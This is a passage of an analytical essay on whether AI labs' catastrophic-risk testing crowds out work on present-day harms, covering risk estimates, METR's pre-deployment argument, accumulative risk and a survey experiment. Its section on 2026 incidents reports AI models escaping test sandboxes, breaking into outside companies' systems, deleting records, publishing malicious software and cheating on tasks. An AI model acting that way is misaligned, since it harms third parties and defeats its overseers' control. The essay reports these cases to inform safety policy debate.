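Some people give extinction extra weight because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. That reasoning doesn't apply to the attack in the example, which would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so someone who objects to arguments about distant future generations can still want labs to test for bioweapons.

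Counting deaths also leaves out most of the harms on the critics' list. Counting lost years of healthy life is one way to include them. If each of the 1,000 expected deaths takes away 40 such years, the expected loss from the attack is 40,000 years annually. Suppose that AI also makes two million people lonelier or poorer. If each year of their lives is 1% worse as a result, they lose the equivalent of 20,000 years annually, and at 3% worse, they lose 60,000. Which harm is larger therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points, which no survey could measure reliably. Some people also reject the method because they think no number of small harms adds up to a death.

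### Guessing at small probabilities

Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe by much more than a factor of ten. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers published in 2024. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording. The average was higher, at 15% to 20%, because a minority gave very high figures.

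In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is about 1% a year, or more than 80 million expected deaths annually in a population of eight billion. On that estimate, a test that cut the risk by one part in a million would prevent twice as many expected deaths as the month on chatbots. Anyone who accepts the estimate will find the claim about proportion absurd. However, the estimate is little help in choosing between tests, because it makes almost anything that might slightly reduce the risk look worthwhile.

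Outside assessors often avoid numbers. In March, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. These judgements rest on much more evidence than a survey answer does, but "very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so nobody can multiply it by a number of deaths.

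Waiting for experience won't help much either. Ten years without the hypothetical attack would barely help anyone decide whether its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the chance of ten such years is 99% in the first case and 99.99% in the second.

Uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring the risk, though. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is:

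0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

The expected toll is 1,090 deaths a year, although the person considers 100 the most likely number. More than 90% of the expected deaths come from a possibility that the person considers unlikely.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. The paper responds to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its argument is a good reply to the editorial but less useful for dividing a budget, because anyone can invent a disaster terrible enough to deserve attention despite being very unlikely. Bioweapons tests have a better claim to funding than tests for most such disasters, because testers can check some of the steps towards an attack.

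### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined the election deepfakes, don't estimate these probabilities. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they expect people to remain in control of it. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay (2025), they also object to basing policy on probabilities of disaster that, unlike an insurer's figures, aren't drawn from records of past events.

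Since they might be wrong, they favour measures that would help in either case. Their main recommendation is resilience, or strengthening society's defences so that no single failure is disastrous. This might mean screening DNA orders in biology and repairing flaws faster in cybersecurity. Their May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, argues that restricting access to dangerous AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They warn that if governments don't invest in resilience, they may later have to take measures that are more onerous and less effective. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan concludes that on catastrophic risks in general "we have work to do but we're on track".

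Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only partly supports critics of the labs. It backs the critics' doubts about high estimates of extinction risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor do expect harms such as inequality. But to defend against weapons, they propose putting more safeguards outside the model, such as at DNA suppliers and software companies. They don't propose moving the labs' weapons testers to work on harms such as loneliness.

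Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about slow adoption is also less reassuring for weapons than for jobs. Millions of employers have to reorganise before AI can transform the labour market, whereas an attacker needs only one capable model and somewhere to use it. They recognise this and make a separate argument about misuse. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that they may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but presents biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Resilience would reduce that risk, but governments take years to build it and labs release new models every few months. Testing could at least give governments some of the time they need.

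### Danger before release

While other critics want safety tests to cover more present-day harms, METR objected that tests just before release come too late for some dangers. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense at that stage because the main danger is to the customer. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, where someone could steal it, employees could misuse it in secret, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended.

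METR's argument treats creating a model, rather than releasing it, as the irreversible step. A company can withdraw a model from the market or stop using it internally, but someone could steal it as long as the company keeps a copy. METR therefore wanted labs to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before staff used it widely, guard it better, and tell the public more about unreleased models. METR still considered release tests necessary.

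METR and the labs' critics therefore agree that release tests get too much attention, but the critics want more measurement after release, while METR wants more before it. Both proposals would cost money, and a lab that adopted only METR's would probably widen the imbalance the critics complain about.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The claim about proportion depends on being able to separate catastrophes from ordinary harms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that this separation is unsound.

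Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. In the *decisive* type, a superintelligent system causes sudden disaster, for example by pursuing a badly chosen goal. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller harms weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

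A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the second type. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and AI has made cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

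If this is possible, the two harms in the invented example are connected. Suppose unemployment and distrust made an attack harder to contain and raised the yearly chance of 10 million deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000. The expected toll would rise by 200 deaths a year, and a lab that reduced distrust would reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as a present-day harm.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the monitoring systems would need a lot of development, but thinks a complicated model is more realistic than a simple story about one machine.

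The first reply is only partly convincing, because connections also help societies recover. During the pandemic, the virus spread between countries, but so did vaccines and research. The scenario also shows that harms could conceivably build up to a catastrophe, but not how likely this is. Kasirzadeh does not set critical thresholds, leaving that to later work, so nobody can yet say how much unemployment or distrust would be too much. Without thresholds, almost any social harm could count as a step towards catastrophe, although Kasirzadeh says that not all do.

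The scenario also gives labs a reason to continue the tests that critics want to reduce. The collapse begins with a cyberattack, a risk that severe-harm frameworks already cover. Preventing that attack might have prevented the collapse, at least until another shock arrived. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give accumulating harms as much attention as sudden disasters, and calls for central oversight of the most advanced systems and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors. Labs could contribute data to such a network, but a pre-release test of one model could not measure how fragile a society has become.

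### Attacks and accidents in 2026

Critics often call weapons and cyber risks hypothetical, as Khlaaf and colleagues did in 2024. Evidence from 2026 shows that the risk of cyberattacks is no longer hypothetical, though the risk of biological catastrophe largely still is.

Anthropic's September misuse report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected Russian spies used Claude in a campaign that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals used it in thefts from companies, one of which lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Separately, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026.

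The report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. These cases are relevant to Khlaaf and colleagues' complaint that attention to CBRN weapons had obscured other military uses. Anthropic has since built evaluations for conventional weapons and for locating people from fragments of information.

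The five biology cases are harder to interpret. They involved working scientists whose research could help develop either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence of research by state actors of concern who evade its access rules, "not of the imminence of biological threats". When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

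David Stiefel, a director of biological policy at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them. He concluded that the debate was no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. That is clearly true of cyberattacks, but it goes further than the evidence on biological weapons, since Anthropic found suspicious research and not an attempted attack.

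The report also can't show how much harm Claude added. Spies and thieves stole data long before chatbots existed, and some of these victims would have lost theirs anyway. Researchers have the same difficulty telling how much harm chatbots add when their users are suicidal. A critic who accepts incomplete evidence of causation in one case should accept it in the other.

Other incidents happened without any human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and entered Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The models also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, though the company said no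 customer data was affected.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real.

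Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no aim beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

These incidents support METR's argument, because the harm came before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as writing that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The incidents also give some support to Millar's view that large failures grow out of small ones. OpenAI traced its incident partly to models cheating on their tasks, a fault developers have known about for a decade, and Anthropic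 said the faults behind its incidents were more severe forms of ones it had already reported. However, these small failures were cheating and recklessness. Neither company traced an incident to false information, bias or flattery, so fixing those would probably not have prevented the break-ins.

The incidents also complicate the case for more testing. All of them happened during safety evaluations, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so tests meant to prevent harm to outsiders ended up harming outsiders. Anthropic admitted that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release auditing. More tests of the same kind, without better isolation, could have led to more break-ins.

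In March, METR wrote that its confidence about Opus 4.6 depended partly on the model having been public for weeks without a major incident. The January incident, which Anthropic found only in August, involved an early version of that model. METR was referring to public use, so the discovery doesn't contradict it. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody has searched the records thoroughly. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four.

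### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

The best experiment on crowding out tested whether headlines about extinction make people worry less about present-day harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies conducted between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

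Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

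The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed views of immediate harms. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, the numbers would be negative. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

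| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

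Only one of the seven changes is negative, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Based on that study's published figures, a drop in perceived impact of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. It points out that Hoes was not biased in favour of the existential worries, since she had dismissively called them "sci-fi doom".

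But the experiment measured opinions after a few minutes of reading, and participants could rate every harm as serious without having to choose between them. A lab manager with ten testers can't assign all ten to every harm. The manager may care equally about two harms and still drop the test for one because there isn't time before the release. The experiment also didn't test whether editors who run more stories about extinction run fewer about chatbots and suicide.

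Publicity about present-day harms might even build support for rules that also cover catastrophes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people became more concerned about AI when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their claim about extinction warnings may now be out of date. In September 2026 a post by a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the danger of superintelligence drew 170 million views, and Smith describes how leading politicians took up the subject within days.

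California's laws offer some evidence that concern about catastrophe need not displace attention to present-day harms, since legislators there addressed catastrophic risk and regulated companion chatbots in the same year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which no longer focuses on bias, is a better example of displacement. But its new priorities included some present-day harms, and politics may explain the change better than fear of extinction does.

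There is little evidence from inside the labs that work on catastrophic risks displaces work on present-day harms. Present-day subjects took up a smaller share of Anthropic's September system card than of its July card, but only because the material on catastrophic risks grew from 72 pages to 86, while the material on present-day subjects grew from 17 to 18. OpenAI added its tests for emotional reliance while expanding its precautions against biological misuse. Its pause in training after the Hugging Face incident slowed the development of new models, but OpenAI has not said whether it also moved staff away from other safety work.

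Tests for rare catastrophes most plausibly crowd out tests for common harms where both need something that a lab can't quickly expand. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that they often share one access point with strict limits on use. A longer test for cyberattack skills could therefore leave less time for a test of long conversations. Specialists are harder to reassign, because a virologist who stops testing for pathogens can't simply start assessing eating disorders.

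After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their work on security and alignment, for a reason unrelated to loneliness or false information. If they published the staff hours and computing power they gave to each kind of safety test in the months before and after, outsiders could see whether the resources for the extra work came from new spending, model development or tests for present-day harms.
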